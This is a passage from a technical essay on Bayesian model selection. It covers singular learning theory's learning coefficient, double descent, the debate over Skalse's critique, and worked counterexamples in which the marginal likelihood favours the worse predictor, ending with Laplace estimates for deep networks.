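Here λ is the learning coefficient, known in mathematics as the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity, a whole number. Halving the permitted excess loss shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, so λ is roughly the number of bits needed to halve the excess loss when it is already small.

The volume matters because n examples reduce the likelihood of weights with excess loss K by a factor of about e^(−nK). Weights with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the marginal likelihood, while those with K below 1/n contribute nearly in full. The marginal likelihood is therefore close to the likelihood of the best weights, w₀, times V(1/n). In logarithms,

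−ln p(D | M) ≈ n × L(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

where L(w₀) is the average training loss of the best weights. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives this formula with the remaining terms, which stay bounded as n grows. In regular models λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives BIC. In singular models λ can be much smaller.

Two models, each with two weights, show the difference. The prior on the weights a and b is uniform between −1 and 1, and in both cases the true output is zero plus noise. The first model has two inputs and computes ax₁ + bx₂, so its excess loss is proportional to a² + b². The weights with a² + b² < t fill a disc of area πt in a square of area 4, so V(t) = πt/4, which gives λ = 1 and m = 1. This is the regular case, where λ = d/2.

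The second model has one input, which it multiplies by a and then by b. Its excess loss is proportional to (ab)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The weights with (ab)² < t form a cross along the two axes. If |a| is below √t, any b will do, and otherwise |b| must be below √t/|a|. Adding up these widths gives

V(t) = √t × (1 + ½ ln 1/t)

so λ = ½ and m = 2. With n = 10,000, the prior mass within 1/n of the best loss is 0.0000785 for the first model and 0.056 for the second. The penalties, as minus the logarithms of these masses, are 9.5 and 2.9 nats, while BIC gives 9.2 for both.

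The learning coefficient λ also depends on the true function. Suppose a network with three weights computes a(bx₁ + cx₂). If the true function is zero, the single condition a = 0 is enough, and λ = ½. If the true function is x₁, the weights must satisfy two conditions, ab = 1 and ac = 0, and λ = 1. In both cases λ is half the number of conditions, whereas BIC would give a coefficient of 3/2. So in this example, the same network has a smaller penalty when the true function is simpler.

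Nobody can work out λ by hand for realistic networks. It depends on the unknown distribution that generated the data, and *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) notes that few values are known. Watanabe proposed estimating the penalty by sampling in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). The method draws weights from a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/ln n, and averages their total training loss. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) uses this criterion to compare causal models because its penalty is smaller than BIC's when λ is below d/2. Variational Bayes, a common estimate that takes less computation, replaces the posterior with a distribution in which groups of weights are independent. In singular models, this gives a different coefficient for ln n.

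### From the learning coefficient to test error

The marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, so the expected loss on the next example is the expected increase in −ln p(D | M) when that example is added. That example increases the penalty, λ ln n, by about λ/n, so the Bayesian model average has an expected loss on new data about λ/n above the best the model can reach. If two models can reach the same best loss, the one with the smaller λ will eventually have both the higher marginal likelihood and the lower test loss. This is the closest theory comes to proving the ranking claim.

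For Inception, setting the learning coefficient λ to d/2 = 824,701 would predict an excess loss of 16 nats per image, whereas guessing gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. An excess of 0.1 nats would require λ to be about 5,000.

The result assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source and that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. ReLU networks are not analytic, though smooth functions can approximate them. The prior must put some probability near the best weights. A condition called relatively finite variance limits how much the loss of nearly optimal weights can fluctuate from example to example. The model doesn't have to be able to reproduce the true source exactly, but it must stay fixed while n grows, and the learner must predict with the Bayesian model average.

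Even under these assumptions, a vague prior can lower the marginal likelihood without harming the test error, as Lotfi and colleagues noted. If we widen the prior in the first toy model from [−1, 1] to [−10, 10] for both weights, V(t) shrinks by a factor of 100 and the LML falls by 4.6 nats. But λ is still 1, so the test loss with plenty of data stays the same. Making the prior ten times wider on a million weights that the data determine would lower the LML by 2.3 million nats.

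The two measures can also disagree when a larger model can reach a lower loss. Suppose its best loss is 0.1 nats lower than a smaller model's and its λ is 1,000 higher. Its test loss is lower once 0.1 exceeds 1,000/n, at n = 10,000, but its LML is higher only once 0.1n exceeds 1,000 ln n, at about n = 117,000. Between these two values of n, the marginal likelihood is higher for the model that predicts worse. The disagreement ends once the larger model's later gains have offset its bad early predictions.

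Ordinary training raises another difficulty because it returns one set of weights. The expected loss of a single draw from the posterior exceeds the best loss by about (λ + ν)/n. The singular fluctuation ν depends on how much predictions vary between draws, and it does not appear in the formula for the marginal likelihood. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, λ and ν both equal d/2, so a single draw has twice the excess loss of the prediction averaged over the posterior.

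### Double descent

Singular learning theory keeps the model fixed while the amount of data grows, but practitioners usually make networks larger as well. As many kinds of model grow, their test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) demonstrates double descent by fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy points from the curve sin(5x). A straight line cannot follow the curve, and degree 5 works well. Test error peaks around degree 20, where the polynomial passes through every point but oscillates wildly between them, and has fallen again by degree 50. With more coefficients than points, infinitely many polynomials fit exactly, and the fitting procedure returns the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. At degree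 20 there is almost no choice, so the coefficients can be huge, while at degree 50 the procedure can spread the fit over many small ones.

Polson and Sokolov argue that this is compatible with Occam's razor, even though the razor penalizes size and the polynomial has 51 coefficients for 20 points. The razor affects how probable each model is given the data, while a model's test error depends on its prior over parameters. A large model can therefore have a lower marginal likelihood than a small one and still predict well, if its prior keeps the coefficients small.

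That reconciles the two but undermines the ranking claim, because a good predictor can then have a poor marginal likelihood. Polson and Sokolov also overstate their case when they write that the marginal likelihood always favours models with fewer dimensions. In Rasmussen and Ghahramani's experiment with sine and cosine waves, it levelled off as they added waves when the prior made high-frequency waves small. Polson and Sokolov support their statement with BIC, which does not apply to the largest polynomials. Twenty points can determine at most 20 directions in the space of coefficients, but BIC penalises all 51 coefficients, which gives a penalty of 76 nats instead of the 30 nats for 20 directions.

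Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2022) proved in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* that the marginal likelihood can rise steadily with dimension. They measured the size of a Gaussian process by its number of input features, d, and let d and the number of training examples, n, grow together in a fixed ratio. When they tuned the scale of the prior to maximize the marginal likelihood at each ratio, the expected log marginal likelihood per example rose with every increase in d/n. When they fixed the scale instead, the marginal likelihood eventually fell in their experiments. If the model assumed little noise in the labels, the predictive loss on new data showed double descent whenever the squared error of the corresponding regression did. As added features pushed this loss toward its peak, the marginal likelihood rose too.

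In the theorem's setting, the labels are pure noise with variance 1, unrelated to the inputs. Suppose the model assumes a noise variance of 0.1. With very few features, its distribution over the labels is much too narrow, and the negative log marginal likelihood is about 4.77 nats per label. With very many independent features, any two inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so a random linear function of them looks just like independent noise. The tuned prior can then supply the missing variance of 0.9, which lowers the negative log marginal likelihood to 1.42 nats per label, the lowest possible. The marginal likelihood improves because the model describes the noise better, but adding features can't help it predict the labels, since the best prediction is always zero.

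Hodgkinson and colleagues found the same curves on standard data sets after rescaling the inputs to be uncorrelated with equal variance. They also found that adding columns of random numbers to 30 features from a set of medical scans improved the tuned marginal likelihood, while adding copies of the original features or columns of zeros did not. They suggest that random columns might be useful in practice but want more investigation before anyone recommends them. The result is awkward for the ranking claim because adding inputs that contain no information about the labels can raise a Gaussian process's marginal likelihood.

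### Benign interpolation

Sterkenburg and colleagues call it benign interpolation when a model fits noisy data perfectly and still predicts well. They argue that classical bounds on the gap between training and test error cannot account for it. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 10% of new inputs. A model with no training errors then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it was trained on, so no valid bound on the gap can be smaller.

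Researchers have therefore looked for an explanation in how training chooses among the functions that fit. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these explanations attribute the choice to an unplanned preference for, say, small weights or smooth functions, call the preferred functions simple, and conclude from Occam's razor that the preference is a good one. The philosophers object that without a theorem about the simplicity of single functions, only the word "simple" supports that conclusion. The classical guarantee can't replace such a theorem, because it is the same for a small class of convoluted functions as for a small class of simple ones. Conversely, the family of curves sin(αx) has infinite capacity despite having only one parameter.

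The philosophers also discuss accounts that apply only to particular kinds of data. Teney and colleagues argue that the preference for simple functions comes from ReLU units and suits images better than tabular data. Batterman and Woodward attribute deep networks' success on images to statistical regularities in real photographs, such as how their correlations scale, that the networks are suited to exploit. These accounts seem more promising than the claim that the world is simple, because researchers can test them against data sets with different statistics. But they would give a different explanation for each kind of data.

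The learning coefficient λ is a measure of complexity with a proven link to test error. But it depends jointly on the prior, the network and the source of data, and the theorem behind that link doesn't imply that λ will be small for the functions people call simple.

### The dispute over singular learning theory

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) disputes the claim, made by some AI safety researchers, that the theory explains generalization. A Bayesian learner's preferences among functions come from its prior and its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, so they cover learners that generalize badly from small data sets as well as learners that generalize well. They therefore cannot explain why neural networks generalize well.

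Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree 4 with 15 weights. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is the product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is the product of five. Both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit the only data point, (1, 1). Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, although the constant is the more sensible guess. A commenter on Skalse's post objected that the constant has by far the lowest learning coefficient, since changing any one of the other 14 weights doesn't change the function.

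The volume formula supports neither of them. With a single data point at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. The constant term enters that sum on its own, so every solution satisfies exactly one condition and has λ = ½. If the inputs are spread out enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds ½ whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 whichever of the two functions is true. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which favours the constant.

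Skalse's general point still holds, although the example fails. Suppose we add the fixed function 7x₁ − 3x₂ to the output of the network that computes a(bx₁ + cx₂). With a wide enough prior, the new network can compute the same functions as the old one. But in the new network, 7x₁ − 3x₂ has λ = ½, because setting a = 0 produces it, and the zero function has λ = 1. The theorems apply equally to both networks.

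In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one defender of the theory accepted that such learners exist and separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all, given what BIC implies about it. The defender thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving it, apart from doubts about the limit of infinite data and the gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about. The defender considers the theory far from answering it, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. The defender still sees progress, since the second puzzle reduces to why the best loss, λ and ν are all small for neural networks on natural data.

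Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the theory does not ignore the parameter-function map, because λ is calculated from the map, the prior and the source of the data. This is true, as the toy networks above show, but someone still has to calculate λ for real networks. His short list of results specific to neural networks included some values of λ for small tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and work on deep linear networks, where λ stays bounded however many layers there are.

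Another commenter tried to supply the missing step. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and we train one with four, the spare neuron leaves extra freedom in the best weights, so λ is lower than it would be if the data-generating network needed all four. Networks would then learn data from small networks more easily than data from large ones. Skalse asked whether this assumes that the network's bias matches the world. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that these explanations rely on this kind of premise about data without arguing for it.

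Skalse's second objection is that the theorems describe infinite data, while the puzzle is why networks generalize from limited data. Classical theory already guarantees that any learner of finite capacity that minimizes its training error will generalize in the infinite-data limit. The defender replied that the usefulness of the limit is an empirical question. He reported that the formula for the marginal likelihood had worked surprisingly well at small n in toy models, but that its usefulness for large language models remained open. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a later post, is more pessimistic. It says that the formula becomes exact for large enough n, but that in high dimensions its errors on finite data could be exponentially large in the number of parameters.

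By the end of the discussion, the two sides differed mostly over emphasis. Both expected the theory to be useful for studying phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in what a network has learned, and the defender agreed that some popular accounts had misled readers about generalization. The stronger claim, that the theory explains why neural networks generalize, still appears in the published summary of *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk Jesse Hoogland gave in September 2025.

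Skalse prefers a version of the prior-mass claim in which random weights are exponentially more likely to produce functions with short descriptions, and training resembles random sampling from the weights that fit the data. A commenter pointed out that this is incomplete too. For any parameter-function map that is easy to describe, a function that takes k bits to describe can have a prior probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant factor. Polynomials obey the same limit and can still generalize badly. The limit keeps the prior probability of each complicated function low, but it does not ensure that the useful simple functions have high prior probability.

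## Solvable models in which the marginal likelihood picks the worse predictor

Watanabe's formulas apply when data is plentiful. With less data, a model can have the higher marginal likelihood and still predict worse, and the clearest examples come from models simple enough to solve exactly. Nobody can compute the marginal likelihood of a deep network without approximations, so when the computed value is higher for the network that predicts worse, the approximation may be the cause. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, or a Gaussian process, exact formulas exist for both the marginal likelihood and the predictions, so approximation error can't explain a disagreement between them.

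### The area under the learning curve

Most of these disagreements have the same cause. The LML is a sum with one term for each data point:

ln p(D | M) = ln p(x₁ | M) + ln p(x₂ | x₁, M) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, M)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the Bayesian model average gives to a data point, given all the earlier points. For continuous data this is a probability density, so a term can be positive. A plot of the terms against the number of earlier points is a learning curve, and the LML is the area under it. Reordering the points changes the individual terms but not their total, so researchers usually average the curve over many random orderings.

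The last term is close to what a test set measures, because it scores the model's prediction of one new point after learning from the other n − 1. The first term scores a prediction made from the prior alone. That prediction doesn't matter to someone who will use the model only after training, but Lotfi and colleagues stress that the early terms affect the LML as much as the late ones.

Suppose model A has a log probability of −1 on every point. Model B has −5 on each of the first 20 points and −0.9 on each point after that. After 20 points B is 80 nats behind. It then gains 0.1 nats per point, so it takes 800 more points to catch up. Between the 20th and 820th points, B is the better predictor but A has the higher LML.

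### Estimating a mean

The simplest solvable case in the paper by Lotfi and colleagues is a set of measurements drawn from a Gaussian with unknown mean u and known variance 1. The prior on u is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After n measurements, the posterior variance of u is 1/(n + 1/σ²), so the prior has the same weight as 1/σ² extra measurements averaging μ. The log marginal likelihood (LML) contains the term −½ ln(1 + nσ²), which keeps falling as σ grows.

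Two models with μ = 0, one with σ = 10 and the other with σ = 1,000, are given ten measurements that average 1. Before any data arrive, the standard deviation of the predicted measurement is about 10 under the first model and 1,000 under the second. After one measurement the standard deviations are 1.411 and 1.414, and after five they are both 1.095. From then on, the two models' predictions are almost the same.

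The LMLs differ by

½ ln[(1 + 10 × 1,000²) / (1 + 10 × 10²)] ≈ ln 100 ≈ 4.6

Nearly all of this gap comes from the first measurement. The wider prior gave values near 1 about a hundredth of the density that the narrower prior did, so the Bayes factor of 100 correctly indicates which prior described the data better. But it doesn't indicate which model will predict the eleventh measurement better.

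The models in that example predict equally well, though their LMLs differ. Lotfi and colleagues also built a model that predicts worse than the one with σ = 1,000 but has a higher LML. Its prior has mean 2 and variance 0.07, which has the same effect as about 14 earlier measurements that averaged 2. With the same ten measurements, its posterior mean is 1.59, well above the data's average of 1, while the model with σ = 1,000 has a posterior mean of 1.00. If the true mean is 1, the vague model's expected loss on a new measurement is lower by 0.16 nats. But its LML is also lower, by 4.9 nats, so the Bayes factor is about 130 to 1 in favour of the worse predictor.

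The same prior would have been excellent if the true mean had been close to 2. The marginal likelihood favors a prior in roughly the right place, and in this case it is higher for an overconfident prior that is roughly right than for a broad one.

### The Fourier example

A second example from Lotfi and colleagues uses sums of sine and cosine waves, the kind of model that Rasmussen and Ghahramani had studied:

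f(x) = a₁ sin(x) + b₁ cos(x) + … + a_D sin(Dx) + b_D cos(Dx)

The true function has order D = 9. The coefficients of its d-th pair of waves come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/d², so they tend to shrink as frequency increases. Lotfi and colleagues drew 100 points with x between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then compared a model of order 9 with a model of order 3, giving every coefficient in both a prior standard deviation of 1. Only the order-9 model can represent the true function.

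The order-9 model fits the true curve much better than the order-3 model, whose fit is too simple. The LML is 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9. The difference of 24.9 nats is a Bayes factor of about 65 billion in favour of the order-3 model.

The learning curves show why this happens. With fewer than about 50 points, the order-3 model predicts the next point better because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. Beyond that, the order-9 model predicts better, but its LML stays lower until n = 297 because the LML includes its worse early predictions. The LML therefore picks the worse predictor for every data set of between about 50 and 296 points.

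The order-9 model predicts poorly at first because its prior is too wide. With a standard deviation of 1 on all 18 coefficients, its prediction for the first point has a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1.7 for the order-3 model and about 1 for the true function's values. The prior is furthest off for the ninth pair of coefficients, whose true values are typically about 1/81, while the prior allows values around 1. Once the data have determined one of these coefficients, the mismatch has lowered the model's log marginal likelihood by an average of 3.9 nats.

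Lotfi and colleagues corrected the model by giving it the prior that had generated the data, with standard deviations of 1/d². After 50 points, the corrected model's predictions nearly match those of the original order-9 model. The corrected model's LML on 100 points is about as high as the order-3 model's, and it predicts about as well as the best of the others at every data size. They conclude that the common advice to use small models for small data sets is wrong, since a flexible model with a suitable prior does well on both small and large data sets.

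A defender of the marginal likelihood can reasonably reply that the LML gave the right result here. MacKay counted the prior as part of the model, and the order-9 model with unit priors is a bad model of these data, as its LML indicates. With a good prior, the LML and the test performance agree. Lotfi and colleagues accept most of this. They do not regard sensitivity to the prior as a flaw, since the LML measures how probable the data were under the prior and ought to depend on it. But they argue that people compare models because they don't know which prior is reasonable, so a criterion that works once the prior is right is of little help.

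### Training speed

Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, used the same sum to link the marginal likelihood to the speed of learning. According to Andreas Kirsch's *On Bayesian Model Selection* (2024), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, they established the link for linear models. For deep networks, they proposed adding up the training losses on successive small batches of examples as a stand-in for the LML. During the first pass through the data, the network has not yet trained on a batch when its loss on that batch is measured, so each loss resembles one term of the sum.

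Lotfi and colleagues dispute one conclusion from that work, that "models which train faster will obtain a higher LML". In their quotation, Lyle and colleagues define training speed as the number of data points a model needs to form an accurate posterior. The Gaussian example is a counterexample. After a single measurement, the model with σ = 1,000 already has a lower expected loss than the model with the confident prior at 2, which would need dozens of measurements to outweigh its prior. The first model learns faster but has the lower LML because its first prediction was so poor. Lotfi and colleagues think the claim depends on an unstated assumption that all models assign the same probability to the first point.

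The disagreement depends partly on what "speed" means. If it means the area under the learning curve, faster training and a higher LML are the same thing by definition. If it means how soon the predictions become good, the faster model need not have the higher LML, as in the Gaussian example. The second meaning is more useful to someone who wants a good predictor, but speed in that sense isn't enough to identify one, because a model can learn quickly and then stop improving, as the order-3 model does in the Fourier example.

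Kirsch also describes later work by Ru and colleagues (2021), who changed the sum of training losses to count only the last few passes through the data, or to give those passes more weight. In their experiments, these versions predicted the performance of network architectures better than early stopping did. That fits the diagnosis that the early terms are the problem.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

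If the early terms are misleading, one remedy is to drop them. Lotfi and colleagues define the CLML as the LML with the first m − 1 terms removed:

CLML = ln p(x_m, …, xₙ | x₁, …, x_{m−1}, M)

In the Gaussian example, conditioning on a single measurement shrinks the gap between σ = 10 and σ = 1,000 from 4.6 nats to less than 0.01. Removing terms makes the result depend on which points come first, so Lotfi and colleagues average over random orderings when the computation is feasible.

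The CLML is also easier to estimate. A direct estimate of the LML averages the likelihood over parameters drawn from the prior, but for a neural network practically none of these draws fit the data. The CLML instead uses draws from the posterior on the earlier data, which already fit reasonably well.

James Berger and Luis Pericchi had already used a similar quantity in 1996 to compare models whose priors are too vague to have a finite total probability. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2020) proved that the LML equals a sum of cross-validation scores. Cross-validation trains a model on part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest. The sum covers every possible size of the held-out part. Kirsch reports that Fong and Holmes recommended leaving out the scores for models trained on little data, say less than 10% or 50% of the total.

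For the Fourier example, Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 85 of the 100 points and averaged over 200 orderings. The CLML is higher for the order-9 model, which is the better predictor. The printed values are 11.45 for the order-3 model and 28.9 for the order-9 model, but the 28.9 is identical to the order-9 model's LML and is almost certainly a misprint. With noise of 0.1, even someone who knew the true function would score an average of only 0.88 nats per point, or about 13 on the remaining 15 points. The order-9 model's advantage is therefore probably less than two nats instead of the printed 17, a smaller margin than Lotfi and colleagues suggest when they write that the CLML strongly prefers the flexible model.

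The CLML differs from an ordinary held-out score because the model keeps learning from the held-out points as they are scored. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with two held-out points and a posterior split evenly between two parameter settings. The first setting gives the points probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second gives 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary held-out score averages over the settings separately for each point, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The CLML uses the joint probability, which is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. It is lower because the first point shifts the posterior towards the second setting, which gives the second point a probability of only 0.1. A model whose parameter settings all gave 0.5 to both points would score 0.25 either way, so two models with the same held-out score can have different CLMLs. This difference matters for overconfident networks,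 for which Lotfi and colleagues found the CLML less reliable.

### When the criteria disagree

Kirsch considers more generally when the LML, the CLML and cross-validation will rank models differently. With enough data, they will rank them the same way, because each criterion, divided by the number of points it scores, converges to the model's long-run loss as the early terms become a negligible part of the total. But Kirsch notes that a model as flexible as a neural network may need a very large amount of data for this to happen.

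With limited data, misspecification and conflict between the prior and the data determine a learning curve. A model is misspecified if none of its parameter settings reproduces the process that generated the data, as with the order-3 Fourier model. Misspecification sets the loss at which the curve levels off. A prior conflicts with the data if it puts little probability near the parameters that fit best, as in the order-9 model with unit priors. This conflict determines how long the model takes to reach its final loss.

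If all the models have the same long-run loss and differ only in their priors, the model whose loss curve falls fastest has the smallest area between the curve and its final level, so the LML picks the model that needs the fewest examples to learn. Kirsch considers this a sensible choice. The LML can pick the worse predictor when the model with the best long-run loss also has the worst-fitting prior, because the curves then cross. In his illustration with three models, each model predicts best over some range of data sizes, and the one that predicts best at the start has the worst long-run loss.

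Kirsch's toy regression has this structure. The data have 64 features, and the target is a noiseless weighted sum of them, with weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on 2. He fitted three Bayesian linear models to up to 500 examples. Each model assumes some noise, so all three are misspecified. Once a model has learned the weights, its loss depends only on how much noise it assumes. The last column of this table gives that loss.

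| Model | Prior standard deviation of the weights | Assumed noise (standard deviation) | Long-run loss (nats per example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.10 |

Model 1 has the lowest long-run loss, but a typical true weight is 20 of its prior standard deviations from zero, so it needs a lot of data to overcome its prior. Kirsch found that the LML did not identify the best-performing model. The CLML, conditioned on half of the available data, identified that model only once about 400 of the 500 examples were available. The model with the best CLML also changed with the fraction of the data used for conditioning, and there is no rule for choosing that fraction.

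Kirsch concludes that all the quantities he discusses can fail to predict generalization, although for this experiment he describes only failures of the LML and the CLML. Cross-validation estimates how well a model predicts at the current data size, so when curves cross, the model it picks with 50 examples may be the wrong one for 500. A score on a few held-out points is also noisy.

Kirsch recommends choosing the criterion according to how the model will be used. The LML measures how well a model predicts a sequence from the beginning, or how far it can compress the data. The CLML suits a model that keeps learning after its initial training, such as a language model that learns a task from examples in its prompt. For a model that stays fixed after training, which is the usual case, he prefers cross-validation.

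In a response that Kirsch published with the post, Lotfi and colleagues said they had never offered the CLML as a replacement for cross-validation, only as a small change to the LML that makes it track generalization better. They added that their Gaussian, Fourier and Gaussian-process results are exact, so doubts about the approximate CLML for neural networks, which take up much of the post, don't affect those results. They are right about this, because the case against the LML as a guide to prediction doesn't depend on whether the CLML is a good substitute.

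### Overfitting by tuning the prior

In the examples so far, the LML underrates a model with a vague prior. It can also overrate a model when someone tunes the prior to maximize the LML. Practitioners routinely do this with Gaussian processes, where the prior depends on a few numbers called hyperparameters, such as the length-scale, the distance over which the function's values stay correlated. This works well with few hyperparameters, and Lotfi and colleagues say that it usually beats cross-validation for tuning them. PAC-Bayes theory shows why the guarantee weakens as the number of tuned hyperparameters grows.

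To demonstrate the failure, they generated 100 evenly spaced points from a Gaussian process and tuned two models on the first 50. One was a standard Gaussian process with a constant prior mean. The other used a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units as its prior mean, and they adjusted the network's weights to maximize the marginal likelihood. With one input and one output, such a network has 2,701 weights, all tuned on 50 data points.

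The second model was able to put nearly all its prior probability on functions that reproduce the 50 training points, which gave it a high marginal likelihood for the same reason that the Sure Thing hypothesis has one. Its predictions on the other 50 points, which lay beyond the training range, were wrong and very confident. The standard Gaussian process didn't extrapolate well either, but its predictions were reasonable and its uncertainty grew as it should.

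If the network's weights are treated as ordinary parameters, it is unsurprising that 2,701 of them can overfit 50 points. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the Bayesian vocabulary hides the problem. They cite a 2017 paper by Iwata and Ghahramani that proposed a very similar model and suggested that its Bayesian inference would help prevent overfitting. They also cite MacKay's advice to look for new models with a higher marginal likelihood when marginal likelihood and generalization are poorly correlated. A wide enough search of this kind will find a prior that has memorized the data.

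Conditioning on part of the data doesn't solve this problem. The CLML scores the later points, but tuning thousands of hyperparameters to maximize it fits those points too. The CLML helps when priors are vague, though even then Lotfi and colleagues expect its advantage to be greatest on small data sets. Its advantage shrank as the data grew in their tests on Gaussian processes that use a neural network to compute similarity between inputs.

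Tuning a single hyperparameter can go wrong in a different way. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 4 and chose the length-scale that maximized the LML on the first n points of each. The chosen value was consistently too large, particularly with fewer than 20 points, so the fitted functions were too smooth. Ordinary maximum likelihood tends to do the opposite, choosing functions that wiggle through every point. Maximizing the CLML gave nearly the same bias as maximizing the LML, because both procedures pick a single value and ignore how uncertain it is.

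In the last of their Gaussian-process examples, they drew 50 points from a process with noise of 0.1 and varied a parameter α, which controls how strongly distant points are correlated. When the models assumed the correct noise, both the LML and the CLML tracked test performance reasonably well as α changed. When the models assumed noise of 0.2, the LML was highest with α close to zero and fell sharply as α grew, while test performance was worst near zero and improved. The CLML, conditioned on 45 of the points, still tracked test performance. So misspecifying one part of a model, here the noise level, can make the LML a misleading guide to another part, here α.

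### What a constructed example can prove

One counterexample refutes the claim that a higher marginal likelihood always means better predictions, but not the ranking claim, which is about what tends to happen. Lotfi and colleagues chose their priors to make the effect visible. The order-9 model's prior allows its highest-frequency coefficients to be about 80 times too large, and anyone who suspected that the true function was smooth would have chosen a different prior.

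Examples in which the LML gives the right answer are just as easy to construct, and the same paper has some. If the data lie on a straight line, a model with one slope has a far higher LML than a polynomial with 100 coefficients and the same prior on each. In principal component analysis, which finds a few directions that account for most of the variation in data, maximum likelihood always chooses as many directions as it is allowed, while the LML finds the true number given enough data. The early terms should also count when comparing fixed hypotheses. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit, where general relativity has a much higher marginal likelihood than its rivals because it could not have accommodated a different orbit. Physicists wanted to know which theory predicted the orbit without first being adjusted to fit it.

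The solvable models do establish a mechanism, which leads to predictions that researchers can check on real networks. The LML should be most misleading for flexible models with vague priors and intermediate amounts of data. It should do better with very few examples, where the early terms are the only terms, and with very many, where the early terms hardly matter. Adjusting the width of the prior should make the LML track test performance again, as it did in the Fourier example, until the prior has so many adjustable settings that it starts to overfit the data.

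## Experiments that rank trained networks by marginal likelihood

Experiments on trained networks broadly agree with the predictions of the solvable models about vague and adjusted priors. But they are harder to interpret because they rely on estimates of the LML, and a bad ranking may come from an error in the estimate.

### MacKay's small networks

In MacKay's experiments with small networks, the ranking already depended on the prior. Lotfi and colleagues report that in his 1992 doctoral thesis MacKay found only a weak correlation between marginal likelihood and test performance when all of a network's weights shared one Gaussian prior. When he gave each layer its own prior width, the correlation was stronger, and both marginal likelihood and test performance improved.

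Suppose a network has two layers of equal size, with weights of typical size 1 in one layer and 0.01 in the other, and the data determine every weight precisely. The best single prior for both layers has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is far too wide for the second layer. Giving each layer its own prior raises the LML by about 2 nats per weight, or about 196,000 nats for 100,000 weights. By comparison, a model that guesses at random among ten classes for 50,000 images has an LML of about −115,000 nats. A poor choice of prior scale can therefore affect the LML more than how well the network predicts.

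### A cheap estimate for large networks

MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which requires the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. For a network with ten million weights, that is a matrix with 10¹⁴ entries. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made the calculation affordable for modern networks. Their estimate has the same form as MacKay's:

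ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | w*, M) + ln p(w* | M) − ½ ln |H/2π|

Here w* is the trained weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of −ln [p(D | w, M) p(w | M)] at w*, and the bars denote a determinant. The formula is easier to read when every weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with precision λ, which is one divided by the variance. It then becomes

ln p(D | M) ≈ ln p(D | w*, M) − ½ λ‖w*‖² − ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + hᵢ/λ)

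where each hᵢ is the curvature of the total training loss along one direction in weight space. A direction with curvature far below λ costs almost nothing, because the data have not narrowed the prior there. A direction with curvature far above λ costs about ½ ln(hᵢ/λ), so making the prior a hundred times less precise adds 2.3 nats to the cost of every such direction.

Immer and colleagues avoided computing H in full by replacing it with a matrix built only from first derivatives. They then treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part by a product of two small matrices, whose sizes depend on the number of neurons in the layer.

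Their method trains the weights in the usual way and, every few passes through the data, adjusts the prior precision of each layer to increase the estimated LML. It uses only the training data, which makes it attractive when there is no data to spare for validation. After training, the user compares the LML estimates for different architectures. According to the paper, "we only need to choose the model with a higher value".

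The experiments covered standard regression and classification data sets and image classification. In their conference slides, Immer and colleagues report that the method matched or beat cross-validation and could tune several hundred hyperparameters at once. To compare architectures, they trained plain convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and residual networks (ResNets), which add each block's input to its output so that much deeper networks can be trained. The networks had from about 16,000 to 10 million weights. Across about 40 models per data set, models with higher estimated LML tended to have higher test accuracy. Among models with similar accuracy, smaller ones tended to have higher LML.

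The slides conclude only that comparing architectures this way "seems possible", a more cautious claim than the paper's rule. The paper defends the rule by citing Neyman and Pearson's 1933 result that a likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test between two hypotheses. But that result covers only fixed hypotheses, not trained networks, so the rule depends entirely on the experiments.

### Twenty-five networks on CIFAR

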